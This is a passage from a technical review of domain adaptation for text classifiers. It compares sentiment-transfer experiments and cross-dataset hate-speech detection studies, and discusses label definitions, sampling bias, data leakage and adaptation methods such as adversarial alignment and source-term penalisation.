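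Other researchers have had similar trouble. Karouzos and colleagues cite a study by Sebastian Ruder and Barbara Plank in which the adversarial loss didn't help on the Amazon reviews, and another in which adversarial training with BERT did poorly on three collections of text from several domains. Gradient reversal also hurt RoBERTa in the earlier comparison by Chen, Card and Jurafsky. However, a more elaborate adversarial method for BERT had a published average of 90.12% on the Amazon pairs, only slightly above the source-only result of Karouzos and colleagues. Wilson and Cook, whose survey mostly uses examples from images, say that adversarial adaptation methods don't typically need the stabilising techniques that image generators do.

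### When the encoder stays frozen

Tran and colleagues (2026) tested whether alignment is still useful with recent encoders. They kept each encoder's weights fixed and trained only a small network of about 6.3 million weights on top of it. The labelled source data were about 32,000 Yelp reviews and 40,000 Amazon reviews. They compared adversarial training, MMD and a supervised contrastive loss, separately and together. The targets were 872 sentences from film reviews and 93 sentences of financial news.

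The encoders were three sizes of Qwen3-Embedding, with 0.6, 4 and 8 billion parameters, and FinBERT, which has 110 million parameters and extra pretraining on financial text. (They also tested RoBERTa, but only with all the losses combined.)

None of the losses made a useful difference on film reviews. The best gain over no adaptation was 0.003 in macro F1, or about three sentences. According to the study's text, all the results for each encoder were within 0.006 of each other, but in its table this is true only for the smallest and largest Qwen encoders. The range was 0.020 for the 4-billion-parameter encoder and 0.028 for FinBERT, and every form of adaptation made both worse.

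The results on financial news were much more varied. These are macro F1 scores, and those for the largest encoder are averages of three runs:

| Training | Qwen 0.6B | Qwen 4B | Qwen 8B | FinBERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 0.309 | 0.632 | 0.421 | 0.902 |
| Adversarial | 0.389 | 0.708 | 0.428 | 0.796 |
| MMD | 0.442 | **0.728** | 0.331 | 0.923 |
| Contrastive | 0.549 | 0.613 | 0.399 | **0.978** |
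| Adversarial and MMD | **0.637** | 0.665 | 0.412 | 0.891 |
| All three | 0.537 | 0.689 | **0.428** | 0.763 |

The smallest encoder gained the most, rising from 0.309 to 0.637 with adversarial training and MMD together. But its unadapted score was close to the 0.28 that a classifier would get by labelling every sentence negative. The classifier may have been doing nearly that, and if so, moving its cut-off might have recovered part of the loss. Even the best adapted score was about the same as that of the 4-billion-parameter encoder without adaptation, and far below FinBERT's.

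Adversarial training lowered FinBERT's score from 0.902 to 0.796, while the contrastive loss raised it to 0.978. Tran and colleagues think that adversarial training suppressed the features specific to financial text that made FinBERT useful, and that the contrastive loss separated the classes more clearly without removing those features. They suggest using alignment when the encoder represents the target domain poorly, and a contrastive loss when it already represents the domain well. This rule is plausible, but there is little evidence for it.

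The financial test had only 93 sentences, so FinBERT's scores correspond to roughly 9 mistakes without adaptation, 19 with adversarial training and 2 with the contrastive loss. Only the largest encoder was run more than once, and the standard deviation of its scores between runs was as high as 0.118, which is more than the 0.106 that FinBERT lost to adversarial training.

The order of training also seems to matter more than the choice of loss. In a separate experiment, Tran and colleagues adapted to film reviews first and then to financial news, using all three losses. The largest encoder scored 0.944 on financial news, compared with 0.428 when they trained for financial news from the start with the same losses.

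The adversarial and MMD results also depend on the test sentences, which Tran and colleagues used, without their labels, as the target text for alignment. The contrastive loss didn't use them. FinBERT's scores may have a separate problem, because one widely used version of the model was fine-tuned on labelled sentences from Financial PhraseBank, the source of the test sentences. Tran and colleagues don't specify which version they used, so some of FinBERT's advantage may come from having already trained on the test labels.

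## How harmful-content datasets differ from review datasets

The four domains in the review benchmark differ mainly in the products reviewed. Their reviews come from the same shop, follow the same rule for turning star ratings into labels, and are split evenly between positive and negative. Harmful-content datasets mostly come from separate research teams, each of which searched for its own posts, wrote its own rules and found its own annotators. Researchers who study transfer usually train on one team's dataset and test on another's. Wich, Eder and colleagues (2021), in *Bias and comparison framework for abusive language datasets*, list context, platform, sampling, collection strategy and labelling scheme among the differences.

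Five English collections of tweets come up repeatedly in this work. Researchers call three of them by the first maker's surname: Waseem (2016), Davidson (2017) and Founta (2018). The other two, HatEval and OLID, come from public competitions held in 2019. Swamy, Jamatia and Gambäck (2019), in *Studying Generalisability Across Abusive Language Detection Datasets*, describe four of the five:

| Collection | Tweets | Labels that count as abusive | Abusive share | How the makers found the tweets |
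|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waseem | 16,914 | racism, sexism | 31.7% | Searches for terms linked to abuse |
| Davidson | 24,783 | hate speech, offensive language | 83.2% | Searches for terms from a hate-speech lexicon |
| Founta | 99,996 | hateful, abusive | 32.1% | Live stream, filtered for negative sentiment and offensive words |
| OLID | 14,100 | offensive | 32.9% | Searches that returned mostly political tweets |

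### What changes from one collection to the next

The meaning of the label changes between harmful-content datasets, whereas a positive label means the same thing in kitchen reviews and book reviews. *Towards generalisable hate speech detection* (2021), a review of the field, compares the instructions given to annotators. The rules for Davidson and HatEval separate hate speech from offensive language, while under Waseem's rules a racist or sexist slur is enough to mark a tweet as hate. Waseem covers only racism and sexism, and HatEval covers only hate against women and immigrants. A tweet attacking disabled people would therefore be labelled as not hate in both, but it would count as hate under Davidson's and Founta's rules.

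Abuse is also rare. *Detection of Abusive Language* (Wiegand, Ruppenhofer and Kleinbauer, 2019) cites an estimate that between 0.1% and 3% of tweets are abusive, so 10,000 random tweets would contain only 10 to 300 abusive ones. Dataset builders therefore have to search for abuse, and their search terms determine both the topics and the class shares. The abusive share ranges from 9.6% in a large collection of Wikipedia comments to 83.2% in the Davidson dataset, while the share of negative reviews in the full Amazon data ranges from 8% to 38%.

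Unequal class shares limit how well alignment methods can work. *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation in Cross-corpora Abusive Language Detection* (Bose, Illina and Fohr, 2021) used a version of the Waseem dataset that was 26.8% abusive. If an encoder gave this dataset and the Davidson dataset identical feature distributions, any classifier's error rates on the two would sum to at least 0.56, the difference between their abusive shares.

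The targeted groups and the wording also differ. Bose and colleagues note that Waseem and Davidson both contain abuse of women, mostly subtle in Waseem but full of profanity in Davidson. Waseem's other main targets are religious minorities, and Davidson's are African Americans. Bose and colleagues also list words that are frequent in each dataset's abusive tweets. Davidson's are nearly all swear words and slurs. Waseem's include "female", "men" and "#mkr", the hashtag of an Australian cooking show, and HatEval's include "refugee" and "#buildthatwall". Few of these words would make good pivots.

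Every Amazon review has a label from the person who wrote it, but other people have to judge whether a tweet is hateful, and they often disagree. *An Information Retrieval Approach to Building Datasets for Hate Speech Detection* (2021) reports that annotators agreed on hate or not hate 72% of the time. Fleiss' kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was only 0.16, because chance agreement, as kappa calculates it, was already about two-thirds. Kappa tends to be low when one class is rare, so 0.16 may overstate the disagreement.

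The labels also depend on who the annotators are. Waseem and Hovy labelled the tweets in their dataset themselves, and one outside reviewer, a student of gender studies, checked the hateful ones. At least three crowdworkers labelled each Davidson tweet. Swamy and colleagues cite a finding that 2,161 Davidson tweets in African American English were labelled offensive or hateful because they contain the n-word, although the writers used it to signal belonging. Few of the annotators were African American. *Transfer Learning for Hate Speech Detection in Social Media* (2019) gives examples of doubtful labels from a related 2016 collection by Waseem, including a tweet labelled sexist in which the writer asks how to promote gender equality without sounding preachy.

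Harmful-content datasets also age. Waseem's tweets date from 2016 or earlier and HatEval's from 2018, and the arguments people had online changed in between. Twitter's rules also led researchers to share tweet identifiers instead of texts, so a dataset shrinks as users delete tweets or lose their accounts. When Swamy and colleagues downloaded Waseem, only 17 of the 1,972 racist tweets were left, so they were in effect studying a sexism dataset under the same name earlier papers had used for the fuller collection.

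### One set of tweets, three shares of hate

The proportion of tweets in the Davidson collection that count as harmful depends heavily on the definition of harm. *Deep Learning for Hate Speech Detection* (Malik, Pang and colleagues, 2023) reports 19,190 offensive tweets (77.4%), 1,430 hateful ones (5.8%) and 4,163 that are neither (16.8%). Most classifiers need two classes, so researchers have to decide what to do with the offensive tweets.

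| What counts as positive | What happens to the other offensive tweets | Share positive |
|---|---|---|
| Majority label is hate | They become negative | 5.8% |
| Majority label is hate or offensive (Bose and colleagues, 2021) | None are left | 83.2% |
| Majority label is hate, or it is offensive and at least one annotator chose hate (*Self-Train, Then Buy*, 2026) | Dropped from the data | 52.6% |

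The last row is nearly balanced, like the review benchmark, but it keeps only 8,904 tweets and drops about 15,900 that annotators found offensive but none called hateful. Much like dropping three-star reviews, this removes the cases near the boundary. Kim (2025), in *Modeling Offensive Language as a Distinct Class for Hate Speech Detection*, found that the main difficulty for a RoBERTa classifier was separating hateful from offensive text, while clean text was comparatively easy to identify.

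The recoding also changes what the classifier learns. In the 2026 version, 69.8% of the "hate" tweets have a majority label of offensive, and the majority found every negative tweet neither hateful nor offensive. *Self-Train, Then Buy* acknowledges that its Davidson results partly measure offensive-language detection. Papers can also get the recoding wrong. Swamy and colleagues say they count both hate and offensive tweets as positive, but the 77.43% they report is the share of offensive tweets alone.

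### Posts with two labels

Differences in how datasets define harmful content raise the ideal joint error, λ. Suppose two teams label the same 1,000 posts. They agree on 850, and the other 150 are hateful under one team's rules but not the other's. A classifier gives each post one label, so it is wrong about each of the 150 under exactly one team's labels. Its two error rates sum to at least 0.15, so λ is at least 0.15.

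The texts are identical, as with the electronics and handheld-game reviews, so the divergence is 0 and an alignment method would have no difference to reduce. More unlabelled text can't reduce λ either, because the datasets differ only in their labels.

An error rate of 15% is serious when hate is rare. Suppose that, of 1,000 posts, 100 are hateful under both the broad and the narrow rules, 150 only under the broad rules, and 750 under neither. A classifier that learns the broad rules perfectly and is then scored by the narrow ones flags 250 posts, of which 100 are hateful. Its precision on hate is 0.40, its recall is 1 and its F1 is 0.57. Its macro F1 is 0.74, and a classifier that went from the narrow rules to the broad ones would have the same macro F1.

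Real disagreements can be far larger. If one team counted only the hate tweets in the Davidson dataset as positive and another counted both hate and offensive tweets, they would label 19,190 of the 24,783 tweets differently, so λ would be at least 0.77.

The source labels would still be useful, because every hateful tweet is also abusive under the broad definition. If a classifier trained on that definition gave hateful tweets higher scores than merely offensive ones, a stricter cut-off would correct many of its errors, and it could be chosen using a modest number of target labels. However, Kim's result suggests that classifiers do not rank those two groups well.

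### High scores from skewed samples

A classifier can do well on the dataset it trained on by learning patterns that come from how the data was collected. Wiegand and colleagues showed this on six datasets with FastText, a classifier that uses word features. To reduce the effect of different definitions, they merged all subtypes of abuse into one class. They also measured how much of the abuse was explicit by counting the abusive posts that contained at least one word from a lexicon of abusive terms.

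The scores are macro F1. The last column is the average over the other five collections, calculated from their results for each pair.

| Collection | Sampling | Abusive | Explicit | F1 on the same collection | Average F1 on the others |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kaggle (Wikipedia) | near random | 9.6% | 76.9% | 88.2 | 69.7 |
| Founta (Twitter) | near random | 14.1% | 75.9% | 87.3 | 69.4 |
| Razavi (mixed) | near random | 31.9% | 64.7% | 83.3 | 65.6 |
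| Warner (mixed) | by topic | 14.3% | 51.3% | 71.8 | 54.9 |
| Waseem (Twitter) | by topic | 35.3% | 44.4% | 80.5 | 58.4 |
| Kumar (Facebook) | by topic | 58.1% | 32.7% | 70.4 | 62.6 |

Veiled abuse is harder to detect, so when a classifier is trained and tested on the same collection, F1 falls as the share of explicit abuse falls, except on Waseem. Wiegand and colleagues traced this exception to the search terms used to collect the tweets, which had returned many about women as football commentators. The words most strongly associated with abuse in Waseem included "commentator", "football" and "announcer". In Founta, the corresponding words were profanities and insults.

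They then ran a Waseem-trained classifier on 500 random tweets that mentioned football or sport. It marked 70% as abusive, but when checked manually, at most 5% were abusive. Removing 25 topic words from Waseem lowered F1 on that collection from 80.5 to 74.7. Removing the 17 search terms instead lowered it to 76.3.

The platform seems to matter less than one might expect. A classifier trained on Wikipedia comments scored 85.8 on Founta's tweets, only 1.5 points below one trained on Founta. But both datasets were sampled almost randomly and have a high proportion of explicit abuse, so it's unclear from this experiment which similarity helped.

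The hateful tweets in the Waseem dataset also come mostly from a few users. Wiegand and colleagues found that one user wrote 99% of the racist tweets and two users wrote more than 70% of the sexist ones. Arango, Pérez and Poblete (2019), in *Hate Speech Detection is Not as Easy as You May Think*, calculated that a program that only recognised the two most prolific users would have an F1 of 87%.

Arango and colleagues examined two neural classifiers with published F1 scores of 93% and 94% on Waseem. Both had let test data into training. One team had trained its word vectors on all the labelled tweets, including the test tweets. The other had tripled the hateful tweets before setting aside the test set. If a tenth of the tweets go into the test set, a tripled tweet there has a 99% chance of having a copy in training. Arango and colleagues corrected both mistakes and then made the test harder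 in two ways:

| Macro F1 | Classifier with leaked word vectors | Classifier with tripled tweets |
|---|---|---|
| As published (replicated) | 93.1 | 94.5 |
| Mistakes corrected | 73.1 | 79.6 |
| No user in both training and test | 43.9 | 34.9 |
| Trained on Waseem, tested on HatEval | 47.5 | 47.2 |

On HatEval, the two classifiers found only about 13% of the hateful tweets. Arango and colleagues then limited each Waseem user to 250 tweets per class and added Davidson's hate tweets, which left 7,006 training tweets instead of 14,949. Trained on these, the classifiers reached macro F1 scores of 51.6 and 54.1 on HatEval, gains of 4 and 7 points. F1 on the hateful class rose much more, from 21 to 53 and from 22 to 62, partly because both classifiers flagged far more tweets. They correctly left only 42% and 33% of the harmless tweets unflagged, down from 96% and 94%, so the macro F1 gains are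 the fairer summary.

### Which collections transfer

Encoders did better, but not uniformly. Swamy and colleagues fine-tuned BERT on each of their four Twitter collections and tested it on all four. These are macro F1 scores:

| Trained on | Waseem | Davidson | Founta | OLID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waseem | **0.876** | 0.530 | 0.582 | 0.598 |
| Davidson | 0.693 | **0.935** | 0.916 | 0.685 |
| Founta | 0.605 | 0.756 | **0.934** | 0.745 |
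| OLID | 0.627 | 0.731 | 0.916 | **0.774** |

On Founta, a classifier trained on OLID or Davidson scored within 2 points of one trained on Founta itself. Transferring to or from Waseem lowered the score by 18 to 41 points.

Swamy and colleagues conclude that collections with a larger share of abusive posts transfer better, because Davidson did well as a source. This is weak evidence, since Davidson is a single unusual collection and OLID did just as well on Founta with a much smaller abusive share. Openly abusive wording explains the pattern about as well. Their OLID-trained classifier marked 97% of Founta's abusive tweets and 87% of Davidson's offensive ones as offensive, but only 43% of Waseem's sexist ones.

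Fortuna, Soler-Company and Wanner (2021) standardised the labels of nine English collections and trained 1,698 two-class classifiers of four kinds, from a linear model to BERT. Classifiers trained on "toxic", "abusive" or "offensive" text transferred better than those trained on "hate speech". They then fitted a random forest, a model made of many decision trees, to predict how well each classifier would transfer. They found that a classifier had to perform well on its own collection to transfer well, but that the training and target categories and the share of unfamiliar words in the target were just as important.

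Strong performance at home is no guarantee, however, as Bose and colleagues found with HateBERT, the encoder with extra pretraining on abusive Reddit posts. These are its macro F1 scores after fine-tuning on the labels of one collection, with no adaptation:

| Trained on | Davidson | Waseem | HatEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson | **93.8** | 67.5 | 51.3 |
| Waseem | 60.1 | **85.5** | 57.8 |
| HatEval | 63.8 | 66.4 | **51.9** |

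Training on Waseem gave better results on HatEval's test set than training on HatEval's own training set. *Self-Train, Then Buy* notes that certain hashtags and terms occur with the hate label at different rates in HatEval's official training and test sets. A single dataset can therefore contain a shift between its training and test sets, and a transfer loss measured on such a test set means little.

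### One rulebook, five topics

All these tests change the rules, annotators, search terms, period and topic at once. Toraman, Şahinuç and Yilmaz (2022), in *Large-Scale Hate Speech Detection with Cross-Domain Transfer*, changed only the topic. They collected 100,000 English tweets from 2020 and 2021, with 20,000 each on religion, gender, race, politics and sport, and did the same in Turkish. Twenty annotators followed one set of guidelines, with five labelling each tweet as hate, offensive or normal. They also limited the number of tweets from each user to keep classifiers from learning to recognise individuals.

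They fine-tuned BERT on 18,000 tweets about one topic and tested it on 2,000 about another. The recovery ratio is the score of a classifier trained on the source topic divided by the score of one trained on the target topic, with both tested on the target topic. For example, a classifier trained on tweets about gender scored 0.799 on that topic, and one trained on tweets about religion recovered 92% of that score, or about 0.74. The average recovery was 96% in English and 92% in Turkish (with an encoder for Turkish), so changing the topic lowered the English classifiers' scores by about 3 points. Gender was the hardest target in English, at 91%, and sport was the worst source.

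Toraman and colleagues used weighted F1, which counts each class in proportion to its size. Because 65.5% of the English tweets are normal and only 7.3% are hateful, a classifier could miss most of the hateful tweets in a new topic and still have a high recovery ratio. Labelling every tweet normal would score 0.52, more than 60% of BERT's 0.816.

Toraman and colleagues also ran other teams' classifiers on their tweets. HateXplain, trained on posts from Twitter and the social network Gab with the same three class names, scored 0.769, or 94% of BERT's score. On a two-class version of the task, HateBERT scored 0.485, worse than labelling every tweet normal, while BERT trained on the new tweets scored 0.862. The problem was probably in HateBERT's classification layer. Toraman and colleagues suggest its Reddit pretraining was to blame, but that seems unlikely because the same encoder scored 0.865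 after fine-tuning on their tweets.

The loss between topics is small, so topic is probably not the main reason for the large losses between collections. This doesn't show that labelling rules are the main reason, because Toraman and colleagues also held the annotators, platform, period and search method constant. Different rules can cause a large loss on their own, as the Davidson counts show, but so can skewed sampling, which hurt transfer in the tests by Wiegand and colleagues even after they merged the labels. HateXplain's 94% shows that changing the rulebook and annotators doesn't always cause a large loss, at least by this measure. Separating the causes would take an experiment in which several teams label the same posts under different rules.

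### Newer evidence

Cross-dataset losses have persisted in later work. In 2026, *Self-Train, Then Buy* trained BERT on each of Davidson, HatEval and HateXplain in turn and tested it on the other two. ROC AUC averaged 0.672, ranging from 0.612 (HateXplain to Davidson) to 0.704 (Davidson to HatEval), compared with 0.5 for guessing. Adjusting for the classification threshold or the class proportions would not have helped, because neither affects AUC. BERT dates from 2018 and had only 2,000 to 7,334 training posts here, so a newer encoder with more data might lose less.

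Training on a single collection may be part of the problem. *Robust Hate Speech Detection in Social Media* (2023) found in a large comparison that some collections transfer better than others, and that a classifier trained on several combined works better across all of them. A classifier may also fail to learn the rules of its own collection. *DefVerify* (2024) tested this with short diagnostic sentences. A model trained on Founta was only average at recognising incitement of hatred and insults to groups, though under Founta's definition it should have been good at both.

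The most realistic test, *HateDay* (2024), used a sample of tweets that represented a single day on Twitter. Classifiers did much worse on this sample than on academic test collections, especially in non-European languages. Perspective, a commercial toxicity-scoring service, often beat the academic classifiers, although it had done worse in earlier evaluations on academic collections.

*HateDay* also found that classifiers did better when the groups attacked in academic datasets matched those attacked in real tweets, while the amount of labelled data made no such difference. This seems to conflict with the 96% recovery between topics, but the different measures may explain it. Toraman and colleagues' score depends mostly on normal tweets, whereas a classifier for a real day's tweets has to find the very few hateful ones. A classifier that was not trained on attacks against a particular group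 could easily miss them with little loss in weighted F1.

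## Tests of adaptation methods on abusive language

In 2021, Bose and colleagues took the published code for four adaptation methods developed on product reviews and ran it on tweets. They believed theirs was the first study of unsupervised domain adaptation between abusive-language datasets. On average, each method did worse than a classifier with no adaptation.

### Four sentiment methods on tweets

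Bose and colleagues tested adaptation methods on three datasets of tweets: Davidson (83.2% abusive), Waseem (26.8%) and HatEval (42.1%). Each dataset served as the source for the other two, giving six transfers. The methods trained on labelled source tweets and unlabelled target tweets. The researchers used scores on held-out source tweets to decide when to stop training, so training used no target labels.

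Two of the methods rely on pivots. PBLM predicts them with an LSTM, and PERL predicts them with BERT. The other two are adversarial. The hierarchical attention transfer network (HATN) uses gradient reversal to find its own pivots, which are words that signal a class without revealing the domain. Adversarial adaptation with distillation (AAD) trains BERT to give source and target tweets similar vectors, with an extra loss to keep what it learned from the source labels.

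The baseline was HateBERT, fine-tuned on the source labels. A further version continued HateBERT's masked language modelling on the unlabelled target tweets before fine-tuning. These are macro F1 scores in percent, averaged over five runs:

| Transfer | No adaptation | Masked words on target | PBLM | PERL | HATN | AAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HatEval to Waseem | 66.4 | **68.0** | 57.5 | 57.1 | 57.3 | 60.4 |
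| Waseem to HatEval | **57.8** | 56.5 | 51.0 | 55.3 | 53.5 | 55.7 |
| Davidson to Waseem | **67.5** | 66.7 | 57.2 | 67.4 | 57.5 | 41.5 |
| Waseem to Davidson | 60.1 | **67.1** | 46.5 | 48.3 | 28.0 | 35.6 |
| HatEval to Davidson | 63.8 | **67.8** | 61.8 | 62.6 | 61.5 | 55.2 |
| Davidson to HatEval | 51.3 | **51.4** | 49.9 | 50.3 | 50.3 | 50.4 |
| Average | 61.2 | **62.9** | 54.0 | 56.8 | 51.4 | 49.8 |

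The four sentiment methods scored below the baseline on every transfer. HATN and AAD scored below 45.4 on the transfer from Waseem to Davidson, which is the score for labelling every Davidson tweet abusive.

Masked language modelling on target tweets raised the average by 1.7 points, but the whole gain came from the two transfers into Davidson. The other four transfers changed by an average of −0.1 points. Adding source tweets to this training lowered the average to 61.0, and adding tweets from all three collections lowered it to 61.4.

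### Why the pivots misled

PBLM and PERL used the same rule for selecting pivots as on product reviews. Bose and colleagues checked whether PBLM's pivots appear more often in the same class in both collections. For each pivot, they divided the number of abusive tweets containing it by the number of harmless tweets containing it. They counted a pivot as consistent if this ratio was above 1.3 in both collections or below 0.7 in both.

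The share of consistent pivots was 51.4% in PBLM's best transfer, from HatEval to Davidson, and 18.8% in its worst, from Waseem to Davidson. Many of the HatEval pivots are swear words, which are common in Davidson's abusive tweets but not in Waseem's.

But the ratio also depends on the proportion of abusive tweets in a collection. A word that is equally common in abusive and harmless tweets has a ratio of 0.268/0.732, or 0.37, in Waseem and 0.832/0.168, or 4.95, in Davidson. The test therefore treats the word as a sign of harmlessness in Waseem and of abuse in Davidson, although it indicates neither. As a result, the 18.8% figure overstates how many pivots change their meaning. Dividing each ratio by the collection's overall ratio of abusive to harmless tweets would have corrected for this.

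### Why alignment failed

AAD did worst on transfers between Waseem and Davidson, losing 26.0 points from Davidson to Waseem and 24.5 points in the other direction, compared with 0.9 to 8.6 points on the other four transfers. The unequal shares of abuse in these two datasets set the strictest limit on alignment of any pair (summed errors of at least 0.56). The losses are consistent with that limit, but it may not be their cause, because PBLM, which doesn't align the domains, also had its two largest losses on this pair.

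Bose and colleagues looked more closely at the transfer from HatEval to Davidson, where HATN did best. Two-dimensional plots showed that both adversarial methods, HATN and AAD, had moved the two collections close together and separated abusive from harmless tweets in HatEval. Davidson's tweets roughly followed the same separation with HATN but not with AAD. HATN found 1,393 of Davidson's roughly 2,060 abusive tweets and AAD found 1,105, while both left about 370 of the roughly 416 harmless tweets unflagged.

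These counts imply that AAD marked about 46% of Davidson's tweets as abusive, close to the share in HatEval and far below the true 83%. A classifier that carries over the source's class shares would produce this result, and aligning the vectors does not correct for the difference in shares.

### How fair the comparison was

The baseline, HateBERT, had already been trained on abusive text, while PERL and AAD started from BERT, and PBLM and HATN started from word vectors trained on Wikipedia. The study did not test these weaker models without adaptation, so its averages combine the effect of adaptation with the effect of the starting point.

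Bose and colleagues found that starting PERL from HateBERT raised its average from 56.8 to 57.7. PERL normally freezes its encoder while the classifier trains, and updating all the layers as well raised the average to 60.8. This was only 0.4 points below the baseline, so most of PERL's apparent failure had little to do with pivots. The pivots still gave it no gain, however, and updating all the layers did not help in every case. From Davidson to Waseem, the fully updated version scored 57.3, ten points below the original PERL.

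The HatEval results are weak evidence about adaptation. Even HateBERT trained on HatEval itself scores only 51.9 there, so adaptation had little lost performance to recover. The sentiment methods still do worse than no adaptation when the two transfers into HatEval are left out. The averages over the other four transfers are 64.5 without adaptation, 67.4 with masked language modelling on the target, 58.9 for PERL, 55.8 for PBLM, 51.1 for HATN and 48.2 for AAD.

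A second study, *Domain Classification-based Source-specific Term Penalization for Domain Adaptation in Hate-speech Detection* (Bose, Aletras and colleagues, 2022), removed the advantage that came from HateBERT. Its baseline was plain BERT, further trained by masked language modelling on the target text. The study also replaced Davidson with Vidgen, a collection built with people and a classifier working in a loop, in which 54.4% of the texts are hateful. The baseline averaged 58.1, compared with 55.2 for AAD, 54.0 for HATN and 53.8 for PERL.

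The shortfall was smaller this time, and two of the methods each had the best score of any on one transfer. PERL scored 55.2 from Waseem to HatEval, where the baseline scored 50.9, and AAD scored 53.0 from Waseem to Vidgen, where the baseline scored 43.5. But from Vidgen to Waseem, AAD scored 13 points below the baseline. Someone without target labels couldn't know which of these outcomes to expect.

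### Pretraining on banned communities

In *HateBERT*, Caselli, Basile and colleagues (2021) collected about 1.5 million English comments from communities that Reddit had banned for hosting offensive, abusive or hateful content. They continued BERT's masked language modelling on these comments for 100 passes, which took 18 days on one graphics card. Only about 17% of the comments contain a word from a list of strongly offensive terms, but the training still changed the encoder a lot. BERT's top three completions of "women are" were "excluded", "encouraged" and "included", while HateBERT's were all insults to women's intelligence.

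They compared the two encoders on three collections of tweets. OffensEval is another name for OLID, and AbusEval is the same tweets with new labels. Each cell gives macro F1 for BERT, then for HateBERT:

| Trained on | Tested on OffensEval | Tested on AbusEval | Tested on HatEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| OffensEval (offensive) | 0.803 / 0.809 | 0.726 / 0.750 | 0.545 / 0.547 |
| AbusEval (abusive) | 0.710 / 0.713 | 0.727 / 0.765 | 0.611 / 0.624 |
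| HatEval (hateful) | 0.572 / 0.543 | 0.590 / 0.555 | 0.480 / 0.516 |

HateBERT did better within every collection and on four of the six transfers, where it gained at most 2.4 points. It did about 3 points worse on the other two transfers, both from HatEval. Caselli and colleagues argue that a classifier transfers more easily from a broad category, such as offensive language, to a narrow one, such as hate speech, than the other way.

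The first two collections, OffensEval and AbusEval, come close to isolating the effect of the labelling rules because they contain the same tweets. OffensEval counts any profanity as offensive, while AbusEval requires an insult to a person or group, which cuts the number of positive tweets from 4,640 to 2,927. BERT trained on the broad labels scored 0.726 on the narrow ones, about the same as BERT trained on the narrow labels (0.727). When trained on the narrow labels and tested on the broad ones, it scored 9 points lower than when trained on the broad labels, because it found only 42% of the offensive tweets. The transfer scores come from the best of several trained models and the same-label scores are averages, so a difference of a point or two means little, but 9 points is a substantial loss from a change of definition alone.

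Researchers have since applied this kind of pretraining to more languages, including 19 African ones in *AfroXLMR-Social*. *Toward Generalized Cross-Lingual Hateful Language Detection with Web-Scale Data* (2026) uses web-crawled text in a four-language setting.

### Adding labelled text from other collections

Feature augmentation gives each word a shared copy and one copy per domain, and it is easy to try when labelled target text is available. In *Cross-Domain Detection of Abusive Language Online*, Karan and Šnajder (2018) tested it on nine English collections, using a linear classifier on word counts and measuring F1 on the abusive class.

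Without adaptation, F1 often fell by more than half when classifiers were transferred to a new domain. A classifier trained on about 160,000 Wikipedia comments scored 0.132 on comments from Fox News readers, while one trained on about 1,200 of the Fox News comments scored 0.493.

Feature augmentation then combined each collection with one other. Six of the nine collections had at least one statistically significant gain, but four of those are Wikipedia collections that share some of their texts. The clearest gains were on two collections of racist and sexist tweets by Waseem, where adding a collection of aggressive posts raised F1 from 0.680 to 0.730 on one and from 0.739 to 0.755 on the other. The classifier's weights show why this helped. Before augmentation, its strongest signs of abuse included topic words such as "blondemoment". Afterwards, general insults such as "dickhead" and "coward"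 had high weights on their shared copies, while "howtospotafeminist" had a high weight only on its Waseem copy.

F1 on one collection of newspaper comments fell with every partner collection, from 0.816 to between 0.605 and 0.775. Its training set has 730 comments, 63% of them abusive, and Karan and Šnajder suggest that its small size or its high share of abuse caused the drop. The share of abuse seems the better explanation, because the smallest drop came with the only partner in which most texts are also abusive. The original score was only 0.045 above the 0.771 that flagging every comment as abusive would give.

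A simpler method is to train an encoder on a second labelled collection before training it on the target data. Singh and Li (2021), in *Exploiting Auxiliary Data for Offensive Language Detection with Bidirectional Transformers*, first trained ALBERT, a compact relative of BERT, on labelled toxic comments from Wikipedia. They then replaced its classification layer and trained the whole network on OLID's tweets. The gain in macro F1 was small for detecting offensive tweets (0.811 to 0.824) and larger for deciding whether an offensive tweet has a target (0.756 to 0.811) and what kind of target it is (0.614 to 0.679).

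Most of the improvement was on rare classes, such as untargeted offence, where F1 rose from 0.55 to 0.65. That class has only 27 test tweets, so a few more correct answers could account for the gain. Freezing the layers trained on Wikipedia comments, instead of continuing to train them, gave worse results than not using the comments at all.

### Penalising words that belong to the source

The method that Bose and colleagues proposed in 2022 automatically finds misleading topic words, such as "football" in Waseem, and makes the classifier rely on them less:

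1. Train a linear classifier to tell source texts from target texts, and list the words that most strongly indicate the source.
2. Continue BERT's masked language modelling on the target texts, then start fine-tuning on the source labels.
3. After each pass through the source data, compute an attribution score φ for each word, which measures how much it contributes to the hate or non-hate prediction. Keep the words that score highly and are also on the first list.
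4. In the next pass, add a penalty for relying on these words.

The loss becomes

loss = classification loss + w × Σ φ(t)²

where the sum covers the listed words t and w sets the strength of the penalty. If "football" has a score of 0.6 and w is 1, it adds 0.36 to the loss. Lowering its score to 0.1 cuts that to 0.01, so the classifier has to find its evidence elsewhere in the tweet. From Waseem to HatEval, the list included "sports", "gaming", "football" and "competition".

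The penalty raised the average macro F1 over six transfers from 58.1 to 60.5. Every transfer improved, by between 0.2 and 5.3 points, and four of the gains were statistically significant. Penalising ready-made lists of words, mainly names of groups such as "muslims" and "gay", gave an average of 59.9, and combining the two methods gave 60.6. Most of the gain from the ready-made lists came from one transfer, Vidgen to Waseem, where the score rose by 8.9 points.

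The method is close to unsupervised adaptation, but Bose and colleagues used a small number of labelled target texts to choose the model and its settings. It also addresses only one cause of failure. It can stop a classifier from flagging tweets because they are about football, but it can't correct for differences in what the source and target annotators count as hate.

### New groups under one set of rules

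A change of target group is a smaller problem than a change of collection, provided one team labelled everything under the same rules. Ludwig, Dolos and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Generalization of Hate Speech Detection Systems to Novel Target Groups*, studied it with HateXplain, whose annotators recorded the target group of every post, including the harmless ones. The domains were posts about race, religion and sexual orientation, and the labels were hateful, offensive or normal. The classifier was a small LSTM network with no pretraining. These are average macro F1 scores:

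| Method | Group it trained on | New group | Third group, never used |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 0.483 | 0.450 | 0.450 |
| With translated copies of posts and balanced classes | 0.513 | 0.475 | 0.475 |
| Same, with adversarial training | 0.517 | 0.496 | 0.487 |
| Same, with curriculum labelling | 0.525 | 0.498 | 0.488 |

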